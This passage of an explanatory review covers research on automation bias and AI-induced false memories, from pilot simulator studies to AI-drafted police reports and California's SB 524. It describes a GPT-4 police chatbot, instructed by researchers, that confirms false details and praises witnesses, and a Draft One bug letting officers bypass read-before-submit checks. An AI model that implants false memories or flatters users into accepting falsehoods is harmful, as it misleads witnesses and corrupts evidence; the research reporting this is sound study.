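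The pilots had not recorded a judgment about the engine before the message appeared, so the study did not use the memory design and could not measure how far anyone's opinion shifted. But the researchers controlled the displays, so they could be sure that the pilots' reports were false.

### Crews, training and reminders to check

Airliners normally have two pilots, and one might notice what the other missed. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues therefore studied professional two-person crews in a follow-up published in 2001. Mosier notes that phantom memory occurred again. The follow-up had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot makes these memories rarer.

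*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a parallel experiment that did compare people working alone with people working in pairs. It used 144 students and a much simpler simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. A computer aid announced events that needed a response, but six of its announcements contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka had told the students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

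On average, the students followed 3.25 of the six false announcements, and pairs did no better than students working alone. That may be partly because the second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Skitka also tried different kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid followed 3.84 false announcements on average. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Training helped only when students were warned about the specific errors people make with automated aids and taught how to avoid them. Those students followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every announcement made no difference. Nothing Skitka tried helped students notice events the aid had failed to announce, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when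 they published the experiment in a journal. In the 2001 study, neither training nor on-screen prompts had a detectable effect on the professional crews.

Doubting the aid did not protect people much either. In an earlier experiment with 80 students, Skitka gave half of them an aid whose instructions were correct 94% of the time. These students thought it was correct only about 82% of the time, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions. But they handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

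These student experiments measured how much people relied on the automation but did not test their memory. If training stops some people from following a false message, fewer people have a bad decision to explain, but those who still follow it might misremember the evidence as much as before.

### Why the pilots might have remembered a fire

Pilots may have reconstructed the evidence in the way people reconstruct a forgotten estimate. A pilot who believes the engine was burning but can't remember what the other instruments showed may fill in the readings he would expect from a fire.

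The reminder before the flight put the five indicators in the pilots' minds shortly before the message appeared. A pilot could later have mistaken thinking of an indicator for seeing one, which would be a failure of source memory. If this happened, the experiment may have produced more phantom memories than an ordinary flight would.

Mosier favours a different explanation, that the error happens during the flight. She argues that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect, so that a set of instruments looks consistent when it isn't. A pilot who reads "engine fire" and then glances at the other displays may believe they confirm it. "Phantom memory" would then be a slightly misleading name, because the pilot would be accurately remembering a mistaken perception.

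A third possibility is that the pilots were justifying themselves. They had shut down a healthy engine on evidence they considered inadequate, and other signs of fire would have made the decision easier to defend. Some pilots might have reported these signs without believing they had seen them, while others might have convinced themselves. The pilots cited these nonexistent signs as their reason for the shutdown, but this is weak evidence for self-justification, because anyone asked to explain a decision will mention the evidence they think they had.

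*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes experiments that tested whether students and commercial pilots rely less on automation when they have to answer for their performance. The researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The implications for phantom memory are unclear. A pilot who feels accountable has more reason to check the instruments, which should make false memories rarer, but if he fails to check them he also has more reason to defend himself.

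The pilot study can't do much to separate these explanations. The pilots gave their accounts after the event, when a misperception and a later reconstruction would sound the same. Self-justification is just as hard to isolate, because almost every pilot shut the engine down. Testing it would have required a good number of pilots who saw the message and left the engine running. If those pilots had also remembered other signs of fire, a need to defend the shutdown could not have been the cause.

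The study also had no group that flew without the message. Such a group would have shown how often pilots report absent indicators anyway, although probably few would describe signs of a fire after an uneventful flight. A group that heard about the fire from a colleague would have been a more useful comparison. Without one, we don't know whether phantom memory is specific to automation or whether any trusted warning would produce it.

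There is some evidence that automation affects the decision itself. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. But those figures are for shutdowns, not for what pilots remembered, and pilots who shut down an engine because of a checklist might misremember the evidence too.

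### A later experiment that recorded what people looked at

No one outside the original research group appears to have repeated the engine fire experiment and asked pilots what they remembered. In the closest later work, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch could check people's memories against a log of what those people had looked at.

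In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid offered a diagnosis. The students could check it against readings such as the flow of nitrogen, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only 10 seconds. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what the values had been.

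Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

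Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had checked. The contrast with four out of five doesn't show that accepting the diagnosis damaged anyone's memory. Someone who notices that the nitrogen flow is too low is likely both to reject the diagnosis and to remember the reading, which accounts for part of the difference.

Manzey and colleagues think that these students looked at the readings without taking them in. Their first experiment, with 56 other students, supports this with a measure that does not depend on memory. Students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted it, while those who missed it, despite opening some or all of those readings, spent no longer than usual. Self-justification can't explain this difference, because it arose before the students had any decision to justify.

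Inattention does not fully explain the false reports, though. A student who took in nothing from the nitrogen reading should have said that he didn't know what it was. But three students gave the value that fitted the diagnosis, so they either misread it at the time or filled it in when the researchers asked. They had less reason than the pilots to defend themselves, since the simulation stopped before the faulty repair could have any consequences. It seems most plausible that they paid too little attention to the reading and substituted the value they expected, either on the spot or minutes later. The pilots' false memories could have arisen in the same way, but three students are limited evidence for that.

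The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail makes people more careful. Of the 44 students who had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had seen it fail also checked more of the necessary readings when the aid was right. In the groups that worked with it longest, they checked 97%, compared with 92% for the other students. Only two of the students who had seen it fail made the error at the end, too few to show whether that experience also improved their memory of what they had seen.

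Many companies could keep a similar log of which documents a reviewer opened. An auditor could use it to identify when a fraud reviewer remembers suspicious receipts that she never opened. If she did open them, the auditor has to look at the receipts himself, because the log doesn't record whether she noticed what was on them.

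## Crime witnesses questioned by a chatbot

In the engine fire study, the pilots supplied false evidence for the computer's false conclusion. A chatbot interviewing a witness can introduce false evidence itself by mentioning something that was never there. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people then remember it.

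The method is much older than chatbots. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who worked on the chatbot experiment, has studied the misinformation effect since the 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched films of car accidents. The researchers asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although there was none in the film.

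### The robbery interview

Chan and her colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants played Pac-Man for a few minutes and then split into four groups of 50:

- The control group had no interview.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions in a chat window, where each answer simply led to the next question.
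- The generative chatbot group also answered them in a chat window, but GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote a reply to their answers.

Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. A witness trying to remember a camera has little reason to think about the car, and she can answer yes or no without disputing it. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

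On the form and in the scripted chat, the car came up once and the interview moved on. When one participant answered yes to the generative chatbot, it said this was correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and it praised the participant's attention to detail. By then the participant had read about the car several times, from a source that seemed to have the police evidence.

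The chatbot could also weaken a correct memory. When another question mentioned a robber with a tattoo, one participant replied that they weren't sure any robber had one. The chatbot answered that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

The researchers wrote the five false details and instructed GPT-4 to treat them as established facts. The experiment therefore measures how much a chatbot harms witnesses' recall when it insists on something false, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

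### False memories at once and a week later

After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions about the video, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone gave one of the false details a 5 or higher. The participants answered the same questions again a week later, by which time six of the 200 had dropped out.

| Group | False details remembered at once | False details remembered a week later |
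|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of the five false details, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of people. On average, people who had talked to the generative chatbot remembered 1.82 of the five false details immediately afterwards, compared with 0.54 for people who had no interview.

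The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey or the scripted chatbot did, and its replies caused the increase. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that people are more suggestible just because a chatbot is asking the questions.

Replies like these might distort witnesses' memories just as much if they came from a person. Chan and her colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a false detail about a burglary after encountering it three times than after one. The generative chatbot both confirmed the false details and repeated them. The chatbot experiment had no human interviewer who gave the same replies, so it can't show whether it also mattered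 that they came from a machine.

The generative chatbot's false memories were still there after a week, as the paper emphasises, but the difference from the other groups had narrowed. The gap between the generative chatbot and no interview shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, because false memories in the control group almost doubled. Nobody had interviewed the control group, but the first memory test is a likely source of its extra false memories, since it asked about the false details directly, including whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. A week later, some people may have remembered the idea of a tattoo and forgotten that it came from a question. An auditor who asks a fraud reviewer whether she noticed anything odd about the date on an invoice could create a false memory in the same way.

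Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, but the averages they give are weak evidence for this. They scored confidence by how far an answer was above the midpoint of the scale, up to 3. The average was 1.02 after the generative chatbot and 0.48 with no interview. Any false memory scores at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros, presumably for people who had no false memories. A group with fewer of those people would have a higher average even if nobody in it felt more confident. The same problem affects the scores a week later, which were 1.12 and 0.68. It is still plausible that praise from a police chatbot makes witnesses more confident.

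We also can't tell how many of the false memories replaced true ones. Some participants probably never noticed how the robbers arrived and believed the chatbot when it mentioned a car. The difference would hardly matter in court, because the witness would give false testimony either way. It matters more for theories of memory, since a person can adopt a false memory without losing a true one.

### What has followed

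The robbery experiment, published in August 2024, was an early result based on one video and five false details. Later studies have tested other ways AI might distort memory, but none compared a chatbot with a person who gave the same replies.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared talking with a chatbot to reading an AI-written summary. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group then did nothing further, two groups read a summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot. One summary group and one chatbot group got an honest version, and the other two got a version that mixed false points with true ones.

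*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a recall test in which participants saw 15 points, ten from the article and five false, and said whether each had appeared in the article (yes, no or unsure). Each group had 36 people. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the lowest recall of true points. They were also less confident about the true points than people who had received honest information. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that false memories were 2.92 times as common in this group as in the group that only read the article.

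The results for the misleading summary are less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues state that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The question matters for casework because reviewers are more likely to read a summary of a file than to debate it with a chatbot.

A chatbot may mislead people more effectively than a summary because it can hide a false claim in the background to a question. In the blog post's example from the shoplifting article, the chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Like the question about the camera, this draws attention away from the false claim. However, the test measured memory for a text soon after participants read it, so the result may not apply to an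 event that someone witnessed.

Summaries harmed recall much more in a newer experiment. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the video showed either a stop sign or a yield sign, and participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours afterwards. The researchers told them to answer from their memory of the video. Of the 328 people analyzed, 83.6% of those whose summary named the correct sign identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one.

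The delay may explain why this effect was so much clearer. Over time, people forget more of what they saw and become less likely to notice when a later account contradicts it. But the gap of almost 39 points overstates the harm, because an accurate summary can also remind people of something they had forgotten. A third group whose summary left out the sign would have shown how much each effect contributed to the gap.

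The MIT Media Lab, where Chan and several of her co-authors worked, also ran an experiment with pictures, in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images again or versions that AI had altered. People who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had the most false recollections, about twice as many as those who saw the unedited images.

### Writing a statement with GPT

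In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the false information, but Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, let people use GPT-4 more or less as they liked. They showed 28 people a confusing 36-second security video of a convenience store robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used the default version, and the other 15 used a version with instructions, based on guidance for police investigators, to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. For example, if a witness mentioned a vehicle, this version could ask what colour the vehicle was, but not whether it was red.

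An hour after finishing their statements, the participants answered 50 factual questions about the video with yes, no or unsure. Those who had used the default version averaged 24.23 correct answers, and those who had used the guided one averaged 24.20. Zhou and her colleagues conclude that the two versions supported recall equally well, but the sample is too small to establish this. The scores varied so widely that the results are compatible with a true difference of about three questions in either direction.

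The bigger gap in the design is that everyone used GPT, so we can't tell from the study whether writing a statement with GPT is better or worse for memory than writing it alone. The scores could have been equal whether both versions improved people's memory by five questions or damaged it by five. Zhou and her colleagues deliberately left out a group without AI because they wanted to compare two ways of using it and considered the risk of memory distortion already established.

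Interviews with the participants show how GPT might both help and distort memory. One person said that the guided version asked about things they would otherwise have left out, such as the shelves and people's clothes. Another had planned to write that a person fell, but changed this to a person wearing black pants after GPT asked about clothing. The question could have helped the participant retrieve a real memory. But even an open question puts some pressure on a witness to come up with an answer, so the detail could also be a guess that the participant will later remember as something they saw.

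The groups did differ in how they judged the intruder in the robbery. People who had used the default version were harsher, scoring 8.15 compared with 10.00 in the guided group, on a scale from 3 to 21 where higher scores were more favourable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unstructured conversations with GPT may make people's interpretations more emotional. However, this was the only significant difference among the four kinds of opinion they measured, and its p-value of 0.043 would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. The difference is worth testing again with more people, because a change in how witnesses judge a suspect could affect a case even if they remember the facts accurately.

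The study also found that how clearly people felt they understood the event correlated with their test scores in the guided group (a correlation of 0.55) but not in the default group. The groups had only 13 and 15 people, so this is still a hypothesis. If it held up, it would be a good reason to prefer guided questions, since investigators often have to decide how much to trust a confident witness.

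### Whether it matters that the source is a machine

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, to test whether people discount false information when they know that an AI wrote it. ChatGPT generated a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some participants saw the article attributed to a human author, "Alex Kennedy", and others saw it attributed to ChatGPT. A control group read something harmless. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics.

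The article made people agree more with trickle-down economics whichever author it named, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant in either experiment. The evidence that the named author made no difference is fairly weak, though. In the first experiment, the data were about 2.5 times as likely if the named author made no difference as if it did, and in the second, about 3 times as likely.

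General warnings about AI did not help much. A passage explaining that AI systems can be biased and invent facts made people trust AI-generated information less, but it did not significantly reduce the effect of the article they then read. ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes did not significantly reduce the effect either. In the second experiment, telling people afterwards that the article was misleading reduced its influence, and combining that correction with the earlier warning brought agreement to about the control group's level. Hasher and colleagues likewise undid hindsight bias by discrediting specific answers. An auditor would probably do better to tell a reviewer that a particular flag was wrong than to remind her that the software makes mistakes.

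These experiments measured reasoning and didn't ask anyone to witness or remember an event. People who changed their minds about tax policy may still have remembered their earlier opinions accurately. The arguments in an article can also persuade a reader who cares little about who wrote them, whereas the influence of a fraud flag with no explanation should depend more on whether the reviewer trusts the software.

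Techno-Science reports that Sim and colleagues told some people that an AI had written the summary of the accident and told others that a human transcriber had. ChatGPT wrote all of the summaries, and the label made no significant difference to how much the wrong sign influenced people's memory. In the robbery experiment, people's ratings of how trustworthy the AI was did not reliably predict how many false memories they formed.

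This seems to conflict with the experiment by Kreis and colleagues, in which numbers caused no hindsight bias when people thought the numbers were film budgets. But an AI summary of a video is obviously about the video, even if the reader has doubts about AI. People may need to think information is irrelevant, not just a little unreliable, before they can keep it out of their memories. None of these studies tested a source that people had good reason to consider worthless, such as software they had already seen make several mistakes.

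### How far a leading question resembles a verdict

A fraud flag shows reviewers the software's conclusion openly, so they can disagree with it. The question about the camera instead introduced a false detail, the car, and gave the witness no reason to examine it.

Another difference is that Chan's participants had to remember a video, and none of them had recorded a judgment before the interview. Their results can't show how far a reviewer's memory of her 40% estimate would move toward a flag, and the 36.4% doesn't predict how many reviewers will misremember their decisions.

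The resemblance is closer when the software gives reasons for its output. A note that "the altered date on the invoice suggests fraud" presupposes that the date was altered, just as the chatbot's question presupposed that there was a car. The reviewer may focus on whether an altered date suggests fraud and forget to check whether anyone altered it. If she can also discuss the claim with a chatbot, she is in much the same position as the witnesses. She might say the date looked odd, and the chatbot might agree and explain why this was important. In the robbery experiment, such replies caused more false memories than the questions alone did.

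Even a bare flag can act as confirmation if it arrives after the reviewer has decided. Suppose she hesitantly rejects a claim, and the software then flags it. The flag confirms her decision, much as the chatbot told witnesses that their answers were correct, and she may later remember having hesitated less. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments had to recall how confident they had been earlier.

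Unlike a witness, a reviewer can usually look at the evidence again, for example by opening an invoice to check the date. Chan's participants could not rewatch the video to check whether there was a car.

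## Police reports drafted by AI

A police officer who has AI draft his report witnesses an incident and then checks the software's account of it. His memory may be the only way to catch a mistake in the draft. But witnesses in the robbery experiment came to remember false details that a chatbot had mentioned, so reading the draft could change the memory he needs to check it.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

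The best-known of these tools is Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in spring 2024. RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast with researchers and a former deputy police chief, explains how they work. Software turns the recording into text and picks out details such as names, vehicles and places. A language model then writes the report, following background instructions that vary by vendor.

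The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it uses a version of ChatGPT to write the narrative from speech recorded by the camera, without using the video. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer can describe what he saw, but he can also delete them. After correcting any mistakes, he signs a statement that he has reviewed the report and that it matches his recollection, then copies the text into the police records system. When EFF investigated, the draft disappeared as soon as he closed the window.

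Some mistakes are so easy to catch that no officer will come to remember them as fact. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) describes a report from Heber City which said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had misinterpreted the sound of a Disney film in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a more worrying example in a 2024 memo published by GeekWire, a technology news site. An otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A tired colleague reviewing the report could easily miss that error, and a year later he might remember the absent officer standing next to him.

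Officers may also remember less if they don't write the report themselves. On the podcast, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, said this was very likely. He asked listeners whether, after a year, they would better remember a report they had written or one they had read. Christian Quinn, the former deputy chief, worried about an officer telling a court that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. These are predictions, since no published study appears to have tested how well officers remember real incidents after using these tools.

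### An erroneous report read a day later

The closest experiment, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), had 432 members of the public read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report about the same incident, which was accurate for some participants and contained errors for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

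The errors significantly impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it. Both effects matter in a criminal case because a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges relies on the individual facts and on an overall impression of what happened.

The erroneous report had more influence on participants who strongly identified with the police, possibly because they trusted it more. That would fit the finding by Kreis and colleagues that numbers bias people only when the numbers seem relevant. If trust is the reason, officers could be more susceptible than the average participant, since most of them presumably identify with the police.

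But the participants had only read about the incident, so they had to tell one text from another. An officer who was there probably has an easier task, because his memories of faces, voices and the layout of the room should help him tell what he experienced from what he read later. However, he may attend several similar incidents in one shift, and stress may leave gaps in his memory for a draft to fill. The experiment is a better model of supervisors and prosecutors, who know the incident only from documents.

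The comparison may overstate the harm, because an accurate report can also refresh people's memories. The same caveat applies to the study where a summary named the wrong road sign.

The experiment also does not show that AI errors are more dangerous than human ones, because everybody read an AI-generated report. Errors by human officers can mislead people too. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) gave people body-camera footage, an officer's report containing misleading information, or both. According to Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled*, the report misled people even when the footage did not support it. Here too, people who identified more with the police relied more on the report. AI could be worse because it introduces errors the officer would never have made, such as naming a colleague who wasn't there.

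### Three ways to protect an officer's memory

Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: active error-monitoring, in which people reviewed the report specifically to find mistakes, and watching body-camera footage of the incident. The researchers call the safeguards largely effective in the paper but describe the protection as partial in a conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate if the safeguards removed most of the harm but not all of it.

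Error-monitoring resembles the review that officers using Draft One are already asked to do, but it may work less well in a police station. The participants had one report and were told to look for errors, whereas an officer at the end of a shift has several reports to finish and has probably seen many drafts that were mostly right. EFF also found that Axon had told one police department about a software bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread. In Skitka's simulator experiment, training about specific errors helped but reminders to verify did not. Telling officers that drafts sometimes include people who were not present might therefore help more than asking them to check carefully.

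Footage is a better source of facts than anyone's memory, but it can't show what happened off camera. The 2017 experiment also suggests that people sometimes believe a report over the video. Watching footage can change an officer's memory too. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* argues that this can happen easily, often without people noticing, and that unrestricted viewing makes officers' reports less valuable as independent evidence. An officer who checks the draft against the video may produce a more accurate report but no longer know which details he remembers from the scene.

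Upturn proposes a two-step process it calls "clean reporting", in which officers write down what they remember before watching any footage. The same order could work for AI drafts. *Writing Alone or Together* describes an experiment in which police officers wrote their own reports of an incident, discussed it with colleagues, and could then revise what they had written. Although 59% made changes, none added any of the errors they had heard. Recalling the incident first may have made it easier to notice when a colleague's account differed. A polished AI draft could be more persuasive than a conversation, but writing first is the most promising of the three safeguards because it happens before the officer sees the AI's version.

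Adams recommends something similar on the podcast. Officers would start with an outline, handwritten notes or dictation, have the AI turn this into good prose, and then edit every sentence. He thinks it is unrealistic to tell police not to use such useful tools. Quinn also wants AI to support officers' work without replacing it.

Writing notes before seeing the AI draft would take officers time, and saving time is the main selling point of these products. Axon advertised that Draft One would cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams and his team tested the claim in a randomised trial at one police agency and found no time savings, though about half of the officers who used the tool thought it had saved them time. On that evidence, a police department that asked for notes first would not give up any real time savings, but it might still have to persuade its officers of that.

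### Forgetting what the AI contributed

An officer who knows that AI drafts contain errors can discount a doubtful detail only if he remembers that it came from the draft. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember whether they made something with AI or alone.

The researchers asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants gave each idea in a few keywords and later wrote a sentence explaining it. They had a chatbot's help for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it, they had to paste in its words and could only delete from them. The chatbot was locked for the rest. The ideas and sentences therefore included every combination of human and AI work, and the researchers knew the source of each.

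About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that they would be tested on their memory of the earlier work. The table shows how often participants were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

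| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied an idea and people had put it into words, they wrongly claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the AI had also written the sentence, they claimed only about 21% of its ideas. People seem to have assumed that an idea was theirs if the sentence was. The researchers showed them only the sentence during the test, which probably encouraged this.

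AI-drafted police reports mix human and AI work in much the same way. An officer who rewrites a sentence around a fact the AI supplied may later mistake that fact for something he noticed himself. Axon wants officers to edit their drafts. Editing can help them catch errors, but it could also make the errors they miss feel more like their own memories.

People who had written sentences about AI ideas rated their confidence about where the ideas came from at 80 out of 100 on average, but they were slightly more likely to be wrong when they felt more confident. A lawyer who asks an officer how sure he is that he saw something himself may therefore learn very little from the answer.

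The experiment also offers some support for Adams's prediction about recall. People recognised about 98% of the items when they had supplied both the idea and the sentence themselves, but only 88% when the AI had supplied both.

Zindulka and colleagues used a model to separate what people remembered from what they guessed. Their model resembles the model of hindsight bias in which people either retrieve their first judgment or reconstruct it. In theirs, a person first recognises a sentence or doesn't. If she recognises it, she either remembers where the idea came from or guesses.

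Suppose the AI had supplied the ideas behind 100 sentences. By the model's estimates, a typical participant would recognise 86 of the sentences and truly remember the source of the idea for about 34 of them. She would have to guess for the other 52, and because people guessed "AI" only 43% of the time, she would wrongly claim about 30 of the ideas as her own. Even her correct answers would often be lucky guesses. People were better at remembering the source of the sentences themselves, which they truly remembered 62% of the time, probably because they could see the wording during the test.

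These figures are averages over all the combinations of human and AI work, so they understate the problem with mixed work. If people had only been guessing in this way, they would have claimed about 35% of the AI ideas whose sentences they recognised, but they claimed 62% after writing the sentence themselves.

People who only read information may be even worse at remembering that it came from AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 German speakers imagined that they were preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants had to pick out the statements they had read and say which website each had come from.

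People who forget which website a statement came from may still remember that an AI wrote it. If so, they should confuse ChatGPT with Gemini more often than with Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used such mistakes to estimate what people remembered. Participants recognised statements well, with an estimated probability of 0.79. When they recognised a statement but had forgotten the website, the estimated probability that they remembered the type of website was 0.12 for human-written sites and zero for AI-written ones.

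People may forget sources in general, not AI in particular. The participants hardly remembered the individual human-written websites either, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have paid no attention to sources in the first place. Zindulka's study did not test a human partner in place of the chatbot, and earlier research had found that people unknowingly claim other people's ideas after brainstorming together. Forgetting sources becomes more important when one of them sometimes invents facts.

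In both experiments, participants had to say who had produced an idea or a text. An officer has to judge instead whether he witnessed something or only read it. That may be easier, because a real memory of the scene includes sights and sounds that a sentence lacks. To test this, researchers could have officers take part in a staged incident, give them drafts with a few false details, and ask them weeks later which details they had seen themselves.

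### Checking a report without the first draft

Draft One did not keep a copy of the AI's first draft, which would have let anyone check where a detail came from without relying on the officer's memory. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said this was by design, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and their attorneys. Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report.

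The comparison with an officer's own early drafts is weak because those contain only what he knew or believed at the time, whereas the AI's draft may contain things he never saw, and reading it could change what he remembers. If the AI's draft isn't kept, no one can separate his contribution from the software's, because the final report looks the same whether he remembered a detail, copied it from the draft, or read it there and came to remember it.

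The King County prosecutors had this problem in mind when they refused to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI. Their memo says that officers reviewing large amounts of material on a deadline will miss small errors. An officer might then testify that his report is accurate and turn out to be wrong, and if he blames the AI, he will have no draft to prove it. The error could raise doubts about his honesty in other cases, even if it was only an oversight. The prosecutors expected that AI might soon become reliable enough, and they left open the possibility of changing the policy.

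Axon replied in a statement to GeekWire that it had adjusted the model behind Draft One to minimise speculation and embellishment. It stressed that officers remain responsible for their reports and must edit, review and approve each one, and said studies had found the narratives to be of high quality. Axon did not address what happens when an officer comes to remember the software's error as fact. The prosecutors were mainly worried about errors that people don't notice, which human review does not protect against.

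Supervisors have to approve each report, but this second check doesn't seem strong. Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which had been written with AI. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written reports, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80. When the reviewers guessed which ones, they did no better than chance.

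Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports about the same as the others overall, but lower on accuracy. Adams estimates that using AI would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th on perceived accuracy. The evidence for this drop is suggestive but not strong, because its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six aspects of quality. All six ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects at once.

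The ACLU takes the result as a sign that experienced police managers are not fooled by AI's polished style. Yet the managers in the study approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, so any doubts they had about accuracy did not make them stricter. The study measured their impressions of quality, not their memory, and they had no memories of the incidents to compare with the reports. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene has no obvious way to know that an officer named in the report was absent.

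### What the law requires

A few American states now regulate these reports. Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports* notes that until October 2025, only Utah required police to disclose that they had used AI. California then passed a stricter law, SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026. CNA (2026), a research organisation, compared AI rules for police in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. It describes California's approach as aimed specifically at AI-assisted reports, and Texas's as putting more emphasis on transparency and due process.

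The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police agencies to have policies under which each AI-assisted report names the program and states that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. As EFF pointed out while the bill was pending, a version of Draft One that deletes its first draft would be unlawful in California.

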